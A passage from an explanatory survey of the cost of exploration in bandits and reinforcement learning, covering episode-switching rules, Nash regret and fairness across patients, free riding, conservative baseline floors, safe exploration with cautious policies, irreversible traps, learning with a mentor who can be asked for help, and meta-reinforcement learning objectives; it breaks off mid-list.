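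The new rule still lets the agent keep a good policy for a long time. An action with a million visits needs about 3,700 more before it ends an episode. But the switching cost can be much higher. By a rough count, an action that the agent takes at every step triggers more than 500 updates in a million steps, compared with about 20 under doubling.

More updates help only if the agent would change its choice when given the chance. Boone and Gaujal explain why it usually would by comparing two effects of new data on an action's optimistic estimate, which is its average plus a bonus of about √(ln t / n), where n is the number of times the action has been used by time t. After m new observations, chance moves the average by about √m/n, while the bonus falls by about m·√(ln t)/(2n^1.5). For a rarely used action, n is of order ln t, so the fall in the bonus soon outweighs the noise and the estimate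 shrinks. For a constantly used action, n is of order t, and the noise is much larger than the fall in the bonus. A bad policy therefore loses its apparent advantage after the agent tries the bad action a few times, while a good policy's estimate fluctuates only slightly.

For KLUCRL with the new rule, Boone and Gaujal prove three guarantees:

- The worst-case regret is of order D·S·√(A·T·ln T), the same as with doubling, if f shrinks no faster than 1/√t. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the longest average time that an agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route.
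- In a fixed MDP, regret grows at most like ln T · ln ln T. Doubling gives ln T, so the guarantee gets slightly weaker. At a million steps, ln ln T is about 2.6.
- The regret of exploration grows at most like ln T instead of T, if f shrinks faster than 1/ln t.

Setting f to √(ln t / t) satisfies all of these conditions. The second and third guarantees also require that the MDP has infinitely many exploration episodes, that its set of optimal actions does not change when the rewards change very slightly, and that both rewards, 0 and 1, are possible for every action. The agent must also know in advance which next states each action can lead to, unless every action can lead to every state. In most large environments, an action can lead to only a few states, so the designer would have to supply that knowledge.

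The earlier method from 2023 ended an episode when the current policy's optimistic value fell too far below that of the best policy. The agent had to recompute both values constantly, and the proof covered only MDPs with deterministic transitions.

Boone and Gaujal ran their main test on a three-state version of River-Swim, a standard hard problem in which the agent has to swim against a current to reach the largest reward. They ran UCRL2, UCRL2B and KLUCRL for a million steps with each rule. Because nobody can observe a limit, they measured the largest expected loss over the T steps after the start of any exploration episode that began between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. For all three algorithms, this loss grew linearly with T under doubling and more slowly than T under the new rule.

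With the new rule, all three algorithms also had slightly lower total regret than with doubling, averaged over 256 runs on a random MDP with 5 states and 2 actions. But one plotted run of KLUCRL still contained a long bad stretch. A low regret of exploration makes bad stretches short on average but doesn't rule out long ones, just as UCB's average of 19 pulls doesn't rule out a streak of 1,000.

### When each round is a different person

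Sliding regret depends on which losses are neighbours. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead ask how evenly the losses fall on the people in a trial. They point out that average regret can be low even if a hospital tests drugs carelessly on the first patients. Their alternative, Nash regret, is

μ⋆ − ( E[μ(a₁)] · E[μ(a₂)] · … · E[μ(a_T)] )^(1/T),

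where aₜ is the arm that person t gets and the expectation covers all the ways the trial might go. The second term is the geometric mean of the people's expected rewards. With the ordinary mean in its place, the formula would give expected cumulative regret divided by T.

A geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Raising one patient's chance of a cure from 0.1 to 0.2 exactly offsets lowering another's from 0.8 to 0.4, although the drop is four times as large as the gain. Economists call the geometric mean of people's benefits Nash social welfare. It rises when a small benefit moves from someone who is well off to someone who is badly off, unless too much of it is lost in the transfer.

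Learners A and B have the same cumulative regret over 1,000 rounds, but their losses are distributed differently over those rounds. A tries ten worthless arms before it finds the one that gives 1, while B always takes an arm that gives 0.99. The table also includes a version of A that tries the twelve arms in random order until it finds the best.

| Learner | Average regret | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|
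| A, worthless arms first | 0.01 | 1 |
| A, random order | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If A always starts with the worthless arms, the first ten people are certain to get nothing. One expected reward of zero makes the product zero, so the Nash regret is 1, the highest possible value. With a random order, even the first person has an expected reward of about 0.17, and the Nash regret falls below B's. On average, five people still get a worthless treatment. Nash regret measures how fair people's prospects are before the trial starts, and randomizing the order can make those prospects fairer without reducing the number of bad outcomes.

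Barman and colleagues discuss two stricter versions. One takes the geometric mean within each run and then averages over runs. It would give the random-order learner a regret of about 0.91, because in ten runs out of eleven at least one person gets a worthless arm. They reject the other version, which uses people's actual outcomes, as unreasonable because a single failed treatment would make the geometric mean zero even if everyone had the best treatment available.

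Nash regret is also barely affected by KL-UCB's streaks, because it uses each patient's expected outcome. The streaks come at different times in different runs, so no late patient can expect much less than the next one. The order of the patients doesn't affect the product either.

### An algorithm with low Nash regret

UCB can have very high Nash regret. Barman and colleagues construct a trial with two arms, one that always gives 1 and one that almost never does, with a mean of (2e)^(−T). UCB has to pull the bad arm at least ln T times to rule it out, and because the rewards are predictable, it does so in the same rounds in nearly every run. With T = 1,000, at least seven people are almost certain to get nothing. The geometric mean is then at most about 0.00001, so the Nash regret is almost 1, even though nearly everyone gets a reward of 1.

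Their own algorithm avoids this by exploring at random first:

1. For 16·√(k·T·log T / log k) rounds, where k is the number of arms, give each person an arm drawn at random with equal probabilities.
2. From then on, pull the arm with the highest value of p̂ + 4·√(p̂·log T / n), where p̂ is the arm's average reward and n its number of pulls.

In the first phase, everyone has at least a 1/k chance of the best arm, so nobody's expected reward is below μ⋆/k. In the second phase, the bonus depends on the average reward as well as on n. Arms with low averages get a smaller bonus, and the algorithm stops pulling the very poor ones entirely, with high probability. The resulting Nash regret is at most of order

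√(k · log k · log T / T).

Nash regret is never lower than average regret, and no algorithm can have a worst-case average regret below the order of √(k/T). The bound is therefore the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

Barman and colleagues improve it in the same paper. The second version explores at random until the total reward from some arm passes a threshold proportional to log T, instead of fixing the length of the first phase. This removes the factor log k from the bound. A third version doesn't need to know T. It starts with a guess and doubles it each time that many rounds have passed. Its bound is weaker by a factor of log T.

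These guarantees allow far more exploration than an easy problem needs. With two treatments and a million people, the first version assigns about 101,000 people by the equivalent of a coin toss. If the success rates are 85% and 80%, that phase alone loses about 2,500 successes, compared with a total of 76 for Thompson sampling. The second version would need more people here, about 123,000, because its threshold includes a large constant. With a billion people, it would need about 184,000, and the first version would need 3.9 million. The algorithms protect against a treatment that does almost nothing, but both treatments here succeed at least 80% of the time.

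### Letting others explore

If people can see each other's results, some can avoid the losses of exploration altogether. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) studies several decision makers who face the same arms, each over their own series of rounds. In its main example, diners choose restaurants. A self-reliant diner learns only from their own meals, while a free rider also uses other people's reviews.

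A self-reliant learner with low regret in every bandit loses at least on the order of ln t over t rounds. Jung and colleagues show that a free rider can keep its total regret below a constant, however long it continues. It can do this, for example, by watching a learner that, with high probability, has pulled every arm at least γ·ln t times by round t, for a suitable constant γ. With that much data, the free rider's chance of misjudging which arm is best can fall faster than 1/t, fast enough that its sum over all rounds is finite.

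The free rider doesn't need to see the rewards if the other learner's actual regret grows more slowly than t with high probability. It only needs to see how often that learner has pulled each arm. A learner with so little regret must be pulling the best arm most of the time, so its choices reveal which arm it has found to be best. Common low-regret algorithms meet this condition. UCB is especially easy to exploit because, as Jung and colleagues prove, it pulls each arm at least a minimum number of times in every run, not just on average.

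Free riding is harder if people want different things. Jung and colleagues also consider diners who put different weights on features such as noise or vegetarian options. A free rider can still keep its regret below a constant if its own weights are a suitable combination of the other diners' weights and those diners have tried every restaurant often enough. It must also know both their weights and how much they enjoyed their meals. If it lacks either, it can't in general keep its regret below the order of ln t.

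Free riding can lower a group's total regret. If 100 diners explore separately, the group loses about 100 times as much as one learner. If one explores and the other 99 copy, the group loses about as much as one learner on its own, plus a constant for each of the others. The diner who explores bears nearly all of the logarithmic part of that loss, and total regret includes no credit for the information that diner provides. The arrangement also needs somebody to go first. Jung and colleagues cite economic models in which the temptation to free-ride drives people towards the safe option, although a risky choice by one of them could help everyone learn faster.

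This setting differs from a clinical trial, where one algorithm assigns all the treatments and each patient takes part once. Boone's patient who waits for a bad streak to end comes closest to this setting, because that patient also benefits from knowing what happened to others.

### When a plain sum is enough

If rounds are interchangeable, none of these refinements is needed. An online shop that tests page layouts loses the same revenue from 19 poor layouts in a row as from 19 spread over a month, and the shop bears every loss. Using a geometric mean would make it give up revenue to be fair across page views. Barman and colleagues call average regret appropriate for utilitarian concerns, where only the total benefit counts.

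The argument has some force even when each round is a different patient. Suppose one plan gives each of 999 patients a 90% chance of a cure and one patient a 0.1% chance, while another gives all 1,000 patients an 89.4% chance. The two plans have almost the same geometric mean, so their Nash regret is nearly equal, but the first cures about five more people on average. Someone who didn't know which of the 1,000 patients they would be should prefer the first plan if all they want is the best chance of a cure.

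But patients often know roughly where they are in the queue. The one with the 0.1% chance has good reason to refuse, and a trial that depends on volunteers can't simply treat that patient's loss as offset by other patients' gains. A plain sum fits better if people take part many times, so that their good and bad rounds even out, or if those who benefit compensate those who lose.

Whether streaks matter also depends on the application. They are harmful if the rounds affect each other, for example if several bad treatments in a row overwhelm a ward or if patients can time their visits. If each switch between treatments takes staff time, a hospital may prefer one streak of 19 over 19 separate switches.

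Nash regret doesn't fully protect the worst-off patient either. In the first of the two plans, the Nash regret is only 0.006 if the best treatment cures 90% of patients, because one patient's very low chance of a cure barely lowers the geometric mean over 1,000 patients unless that chance is extremely close to zero. To rule out such a low chance, the designer has to guarantee every patient a minimum chance of a cure.

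## How can losses be limited when some mistakes are unacceptable or cannot be undone?

A guaranteed minimum is easiest to set when a reliable way of acting already exists, such as a hospital's current treatment or a website's existing recommendation system. A designer can let an agent explore on the condition that it never falls far behind this baseline.

### A floor under the total reward

Let μ(b) be the mean reward of the baseline arm b. The conservative constraint requires that, at every time t,

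μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ(b),

where aᵢ is the arm the agent pulls in round i and α is the share of the baseline's reward that it may give up. The agent still tries to minimise regret, but only within this limit. The formula uses mean rewards, so bad luck alone can't break the constraint.

The agent can keep its total reward at or above the floor by building up a surplus before it explores. With a baseline reward of 0.6 per round and α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.54 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.06 to the surplus. A round on an unknown arm might yield nothing and reduce the surplus by 0.54, so the agent needs nine baseline rounds to build up enough surplus for one exploratory round. After those ten rounds, its total reward is at least 5.4, which is the floor. At α = 0.01, it needs 99 baseline rounds for each exploratory one.

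The floor protects early reward by delaying exploration, but the delay itself loses reward if the baseline isn't the best arm. If the unknown arm's true mean is 0.8, nine baseline rounds lose 1.8, and 99 lose 19.8.

In a bandit this delay is temporary. The constraint lets the agent fall behind the baseline by a fixed amount per round, while a good learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose this total loss is at most √(10t) after t rounds. With α = 0.1 the constraint allows a loss of 0.06t, which exceeds √(10t) from about round 2,800 onwards, so the floor no longer restricts the agent. With α = 0.01, which makes the floor ten times as strict, this takes a hundred times as long, until about round 278,000.

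In 2016, Wu and colleagues added such a floor to UCB. Their algorithm, CUCB, pulls the arm that UCB proposes if the total reward would stay above the floor even under pessimistic estimates, and otherwise pulls the baseline. In a simulation in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), CUCB had much higher regret than UCB, but a version that could check the constraint exactly had almost the same regret as UCB. Most of the extra regret therefore came from CUCB's overly cautious estimate of its total reward rather than from the floor itself.

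Their own algorithm, CLUCB2, estimates the total from the rewards the agent has received. It also checks every arm against the floor, so when the arm UCB would choose is too risky, it can often try another informative arm instead of returning to the baseline. The floor adds a term proportional to 1/(α·μ(b))² to the regret bound, and this term doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The term is smaller if the agent has to meet the floor only at checkpoints, such as a manager's review every few days, because the agent can then fall below the floor between checkpoints and recover before the next one.

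### Why the floor is harder to enforce in an MDP

In an MDP, an exploratory action can take the agent to a state where even the baseline policy earns little, so switching back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) show in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that even stating the constraint is difficult.

The adopted constraint applies to the sequence of policies the agent has used so far. On average, that sequence must earn from the starting state at least 1 − α times what the baseline would earn over the same period. Another option is to compare the policies' long-run average rewards, but these can differ greatly from what the agent collects over a short period from a particular state. If the constraint compares the rewards actually collected, even the best policy can violate it through bad luck. Averaging over everything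 the learning algorithm might do removes the luck, but the agent sees only one run and can't estimate that average well.

The CUCRL2 algorithm adds a check to UCRL2. Before adopting a new policy, it pessimistically estimates what all its policies have earned, with an allowance for every change of policy because each new policy may have started in an unfavourable state. It must also evaluate the new policy before the length of its run is known, so it lets each run last at most one step longer than the previous one. If the total could fall below the floor, it uses the baseline for that run instead.

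CUCRL2's regret is still of order √T. But its bound on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T, while in a bandit the number stays constant. When the environment resets after each episode, the number of baseline episodes a similar algorithm needs grows only logarithmically.

Without resets, the proof requires every policy to keep visiting every state, which is a stronger condition than UCRL2 requires. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a conservative algorithm can work without this condition. Because it assumes that the agent can reverse any mistake, the guarantee protects against low reward but not against permanent damage.

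The test of CUCRL2 used a simulated stockroom, where a manager orders goods each month to meet random demand. The baseline policy earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy earned 0.603, so following the baseline for all 70,000 steps would lose about 2,660. CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout at every level of α tested. UCRL2 found a good policy sooner but often violated the constraint during the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

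CUCRL2 builds a model of every state, which isn't possible in large or continuous environments. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) avoid the model by estimating a new policy's value from episodes the agent has already completed, giving more weight to those the new policy would make more likely. The new policy must therefore behave enough like the earlier ones for their episodes to be informative about it. In their regret bound, the term that comes from the floor depends only logarithmically on the number of episodes.

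### A floor in every episode

If an agent can save up a budget over many good episodes, it is allowed a terrible one later. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires that, with high probability, the policies in all episodes have an expected reward above the floor. The agent can't use earlier good episodes to offset a policy that falls below it.

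An agent can keep its expected reward from falling below a floor by mixing an untested policy with a baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 6 per episode, the floor is 5.4 and the untested policy might earn nothing. If the agent uses the untested policy with probability 10% and the baseline otherwise, its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, mixes the policies at every step, taking the exploratory policy's action with probability ρ and the baseline's otherwise. It keeps ρ small enough that a pessimistic estimate of the mixture's expected reward stays above the floor. As data come in, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and ρ can rise.

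Li and colleagues motivate their constraint with a robot that shouldn't damage itself while it learns to walk. However, the constraint applies only to the expected reward of an episode, so in the blending example, one episode in ten may still earn nothing.

Over K episodes, StepMix's regret is at most on the order of

√(S·A·H³·K) + S·A·H³·G/κ²,

leaving out logarithms. G is the gap between the best policy and the baseline, and κ is the distance between the baseline and the floor. The first term is the usual worst-case rate, about 390,000 in the earlier example with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode. With G = 1, the floor adds about 42,000 if κ is 0.6, but 1.5 million if κ is 0.1.

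Part of this extra loss is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under the weaker constraint on total reward, the floor makes any algorithm lose at least on the order of S·A·H³·G/(κ(κ + G)). StepMix's term is larger by a factor of 1 + G/κ, which is 2.7 and 11 in the two examples. So when the floor is very close to the baseline, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the requirement and how much from the algorithm.

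### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

In robotics, the main concern is often a harm, such as a collision, that the reward may not reflect. Designers can give the agent a second signal, the cost, and limit the expected discounted cost of an episode to a budget d. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for this case. SOOPER starts with a policy prior, the paper's term for a cautious policy that the designer has trained in a simulator or on old data.

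Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit d, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy immediately. For example, ignoring discounting, if d is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent may try a shortcut if the estimate is 3, but not if it is 5.

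The estimates come from several neural networks that predict how the environment will respond. Where their predictions disagree, the method adds a penalty to the estimated cost. The agent trains in simulations generated by these networks, so its mistakes there cause no real harm. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers only when it can earn more without them. It also gets a bonus for visiting areas where the predictions are uncertain, and the data it collects there let more actions pass the check later.

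Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the cumulative regret over N episodes by a term of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the environment. For the average regret to go to zero, Γ must grow more slowly than about N^(1/7), as it does if the environment responds very smoothly to actions. Some earlier methods had guarantees only for simple regret. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the true environment lies within the model's stated uncertainty.

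In five simulated tasks, the agent faced different physics from those the cautious policy had trained under. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training in all five, and it earned at least as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within the budget. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five repetitions and met the constraint throughout.

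In the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues estimated the cost by averaging over 128 runs, so a single run could exceed the budget. The method also needs a reset after each episode. They leave two problems for future work: learning from one continuous run and limiting the probability of reaching particular states.

### Two doors

Without resets, one mistake can reduce the agent's reward for the rest of the run. A trap is a state from which the agent can never again reach the reward it could have had. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. It earns 1 in every round behind one door and 0 behind the other. The good door is on the left in world 1 and on the right in world 2, and the agent can't tell which world it is in.

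Let p be the probability that it opens the left door. Over T rounds, its expected regret is

(1 − p)·T in world 1 and p·T in world 2.

The regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Every agent therefore has linear regret in at least one world. The agent learns which world it is in after the first round, when it can no longer use the information. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar pair of environments to explain why no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without further assumptions.

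A surplus of past reward can't make up for a permanent loss. An agent that has spent 900 rounds on the 0.6 baseline with α = 0.1 has a surplus of 54. If it then enters a trap with zero reward, it uses up the surplus in 100 rounds and stays below the floor from then on. Following a baseline that avoids the trap keeps the agent safe, but the agent never learns whether an untried door leads to something better.

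Standard theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment resets, by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or by measuring regret only at the states the agent visits, which leaves out lasting damage. Kosoy points out that in sufficiently general environments, algorithms with low regret by this last measure eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, with two actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent that has learned to avoid a trap still takes the action leading into it on 5% of its visits to the state before it. After 100 visits, the chance that it has entered the trap is 99.4%.

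These assumptions suit a board game or a simulator, but not a spacecraft or an operation on a patient, two of Kosoy's examples, unless a simulator is accurate enough for the agent to learn the task there first.

### Handing the decision to an adviser

An agent can avoid trying unknown actions itself if someone else knows which ones are safe. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent watches. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that lowers the long-run value the agent can reach, and must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

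The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs, and follow the policy that is best under it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check that the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. If not, delegate.
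3. Update the beliefs after every round, and remove any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-door example, the adviser opens only the left door in world 1 and only the right door in world 2. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the adviser and learns from the adviser's choice which world it is in.

The agent can end up doing much better than its adviser. In a bandit, no single pull does lasting harm, so even an adviser who picks arms at random meets both conditions if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to that adviser would never improve.

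Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the starting state, with a discount factor γ. The regret is at most on the order of 1/(1−γ)^(3/4), while the highest possible loss is 1/(1−γ). Ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. The number of delegations is on the order of 1/(1−γ)^(1/4), or 10 in this example.

But the constants can be very large. Both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses N at least as fast as N^1.5, which is a million for 10,000 hypotheses. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis and then treat a fatal action as safe. The threshold in the third step limits this risk, but it has to shrink as γ approaches 1, so the designer must know γ in advance.

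### Multiplying the chances of survival

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong requirement, since real situations vary endlessly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without one. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input, such as a medical scan, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

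μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T,

and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, with both evaluated on the inputs that occur.

The product of the per-round chances of survival shows how small risks accumulate. With a risk of 0.1% per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 37%. The average payoff is still 0.999, and so is the geometric mean, which Barman and colleagues use in Nash regret. For a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds, the risk per round has to be about 0.001%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to go to zero as T grows, whereas the standard goal is only for the average regret to do so.

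The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns from the mentor alone, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that taking the mentor's action for a different input x′ when the input is x lowers the chance of survival by at most

L · (distance between x and x′)

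for some constant L. Advice about a 3 mm spot on a scan should be nearly as good for a spot of 3.1 mm.

### When asking is not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for advice in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues use inputs between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the middle. The safe action can differ from one section to the next, so advice about one section is useless in another.

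Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent can ask the mentor about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. These actions carry an average risk of 0.0025% each, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 0.001%, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

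There must be too many sections for the agent to ask about each one, but few enough relative to the number of rounds, T, that each mistake still carries enough risk. As long as the number of questions grows more slowly than T, some number of sections meets both conditions, and the worst-case regret approaches 1, its highest possible value.

The example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result if the agent knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off leads to operating on only the smaller of two spots. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs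 are random and not too concentrated in any small region. If an opponent can choose the inputs freely, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition that the cut-off rules don't meet.

The algorithm queries the mentor at random times to find out which policies in the class match the mentor, which limits how often it makes mistakes. It also queries the mentor when the policy it is about to follow proposes an action that the mentor hasn't shown it for any similar input, which limits the harm from each mistake. For a longer run, the designer sets a stricter standard of similarity, so the total risk can fall even though there are more rounds in which something could go wrong.

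### From survival to reward

Most tasks involve more than avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent can make irreversible mistakes, never gets a reset and may never see the same state twice. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same starting state. Under local generalisation and the same kind of limit on the mentor's policies, both this regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than T.

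To connect survival to reward, the proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs. The agent's behaviour therefore does not depend on them, so the bound on its risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. This lets Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent transition probabilities in the MDP. They then split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in a given state.

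The 2025 paper also gives a new algorithm for the survival problem. The table compares the rates for the two algorithms over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Extra risk" is the agent's chance of catastrophe minus the mentor's, summed over all rounds, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input.

| n | Extra risk, 2024 | Rounds with a question, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Rounds with a question, 2025 |
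|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks its mentor for help in more than half of the rounds, and the bound on its extra risk is still high. The 2025 algorithm would need 10²² rounds to bring this down to one round in ten. The agent needs an example near every input it might face, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The theorems show that an agent can learn safely and gradually become independent of its mentor, but these rates are far too slow for inputs as complex as medical images, unless a few features capture everything that matters.

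### How good does the mentor have to be?

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. If a mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, their chance of getting through a million rounds without causing one is about 0.005%. Compared with this mentor, an agent that is certain to fail has a regret of only 0.00005, so low regret doesn't show that an agent is safe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

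Kosoy's adviser must never make a fatal mistake, but may be far from optimal in other ways. Plaut and colleagues' agent aims only to match its mentor. If the mentor is safe but mediocre, the agent can remain mediocre and still have no regret.

Human mentors may also be least reliable when the agent needs them most, because it asks about inputs unlike any it has seen, and these may be new to the mentor too. If the agent follows bad advice, the mistake doesn't count as regret, because the mentor would have made it as well.

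The agent must also recognise when an input is unfamiliar. It needs a measure of distance that reflects danger, but it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of the inputs. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better measure would place them far apart, and acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar states is difficult.

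A mentor is most realistic where people already supervise the work and have time to respond, as when a doctor reviews an automated diagnosis. Providing one for fast decisions is much harder. The race car in Wendl and colleagues' experiment made 60 decisions per second, so asking the mentor in 10% of the rounds would mean six questions a second. A cautious policy can take over at that speed, but someone has to check beforehand that it is safe in every state where the agent might need it.

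An agent that asks a mentor for help can lose less reward to exploration, but it uses the mentor's time. Kosoy counts the questions separately from regret, as do Plaut and colleagues in both of their papers. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues note that it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. A designer who can treat each question as a set loss of reward could add it to the reward lost, but would still have to decide how much reward would justify a small chance of catastrophe.

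## Can agents be trained to weigh the cost of exploring?

The exploration rules described so far, including UCB and Thompson sampling, are hand-designed. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns how to explore a new task by training on many different tasks. The designer chooses the training objective, which determines which losses count.

### Free episodes and counted episodes

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses the example of a robot chef that has to find the pots and spices in each new kitchen because every layout is different. Each kitchen is a task, and the robot's time there is a trial of H episodes. Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the robot adapts to one kitchen during a trial. In the outer loop, the training algorithm uses the results from many kitchens to adjust the parameters θ, which determine how the robot adapts.

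The objective is

𝒥(θ) = E[G_K + G_(K+1) + … + G_(H−1)],

where G_i is the return of episode i, counted from 0, and the average covers the tasks as well as chance. K is the number of episodes at the start of a trial whose reward doesn't count. With K = 0, reward counts from the first step. With K = H − 1, only the last episode counts, as in simple regret.

A two-armed bandit shows how K changes behaviour. One arm is safe and gives a reward of 0.6, and the other is unknown, with a uniform prior. The agent has three episodes of one pull each.

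| K | Counted reward if the agent starts with the unknown arm | Counted reward if it never tries that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.783 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.283 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

With K = 0, the agent should stay on the safe arm. With K = 1 or 2, it should start with the unknown arm, even if that first pull lost 100 on average, because the objective doesn't count that loss. Beck and colleagues note that a free exploration period allows more risk-taking. This suits a robot that practises in a laboratory kitchen, but not one that starts work in somebody's home.

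Whatever the value of K, the objective doesn't count what the agent loses during meta-training, because 𝒥(θ) scores the finished parameters, much as J(π) scores a finished policy. If meta-training is done in a simulator, those losses are only computing time, but there may be a lot of it. According to Beck and colleagues, meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training. Suppose meta-training takes 100 million steps and then saves 200,000 steps on each new task. If all steps count the same, the steps saved equal the steps spent after 500 tasks. If a mistake in a real kitchen matters much more than a simulated one, meta-training becomes worthwhile after far fewer tasks.

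### Memory in place of Bayes' rule

An agent in a new task doesn't know which task it is in, so its best action depends on its whole history in the trial, as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

RL², which two research groups proposed independently in 2016, gives the agent this history through a recurrent neural network, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Training repeats these steps:

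1. Draw a task at random and clear the network's memory.
2. Run a whole trial. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action and the reward from that action. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next, while its weights stay fixed.
3. After a batch of trials, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to change the weights in the direction that raises total reward.

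The network starts every task with the same weights and an empty memory, so it can adapt to a task only through what it remembers of that task. With K = 0, the training objective is the score that the Bayes-optimal policy maximises when its prior is the distribution of training tasks. A sufficiently flexible network that reached the maximum would therefore act Bayes-optimally, although it never applies Bayes' rule. VariBAD, a later method, trains one part of the agent to estimate a belief about the task and another to act on that belief.

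The designer no longer has to write down a prior, but the choice of training tasks amounts to one and can mislead the agent in the same way if it is wrong. Beck and colleagues write that researchers often study the problem of tasks unlike those in training.

The approach also needs enough memory. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a transformer learned to play three-armed bandits that stayed the same for a number of episodes before changing. The longer each bandit lasted, the more the agent gained from early exploration. When the researchers shortened the history available to the network, reward dropped sharply, and below a certain length the agent didn't explore at all.

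### How the cost of exploring can stop an agent from learning to explore

The Bayes-optimal policy is the best one under the K = 0 objective, but training may never reach it. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) identify a type of task where training usually doesn't. In these tasks, exploring means giving up immediate reward, which is worthwhile only if the agent then reliably uses what it has found.

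One of their examples is a dark grid in which the agent can't see its surroundings. Some squares hold a reward, drawn uniformly from −4 to 2, which the agent can collect once per episode. A first visit to one of these squares loses 1 on average. But a third of the rewards are positive, with an average of 1, so if the agent returns only to the good squares, each square it has tried gains it an average of 1/3 in each later episode. It needs more than three later episodes to come out ahead. In a trial of ten episodes, a visit in the first episode therefore earns an average of −1 + 9 × 1/3 = 2 overall.

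An untrained agent doesn't return reliably. If it goes back to a good square with probability q in each later episode, the visit earns −1 + 3q, which is negative for q below 1/3. Norman and Clune describe what happens next:

1. At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random and can't make use of what it finds.
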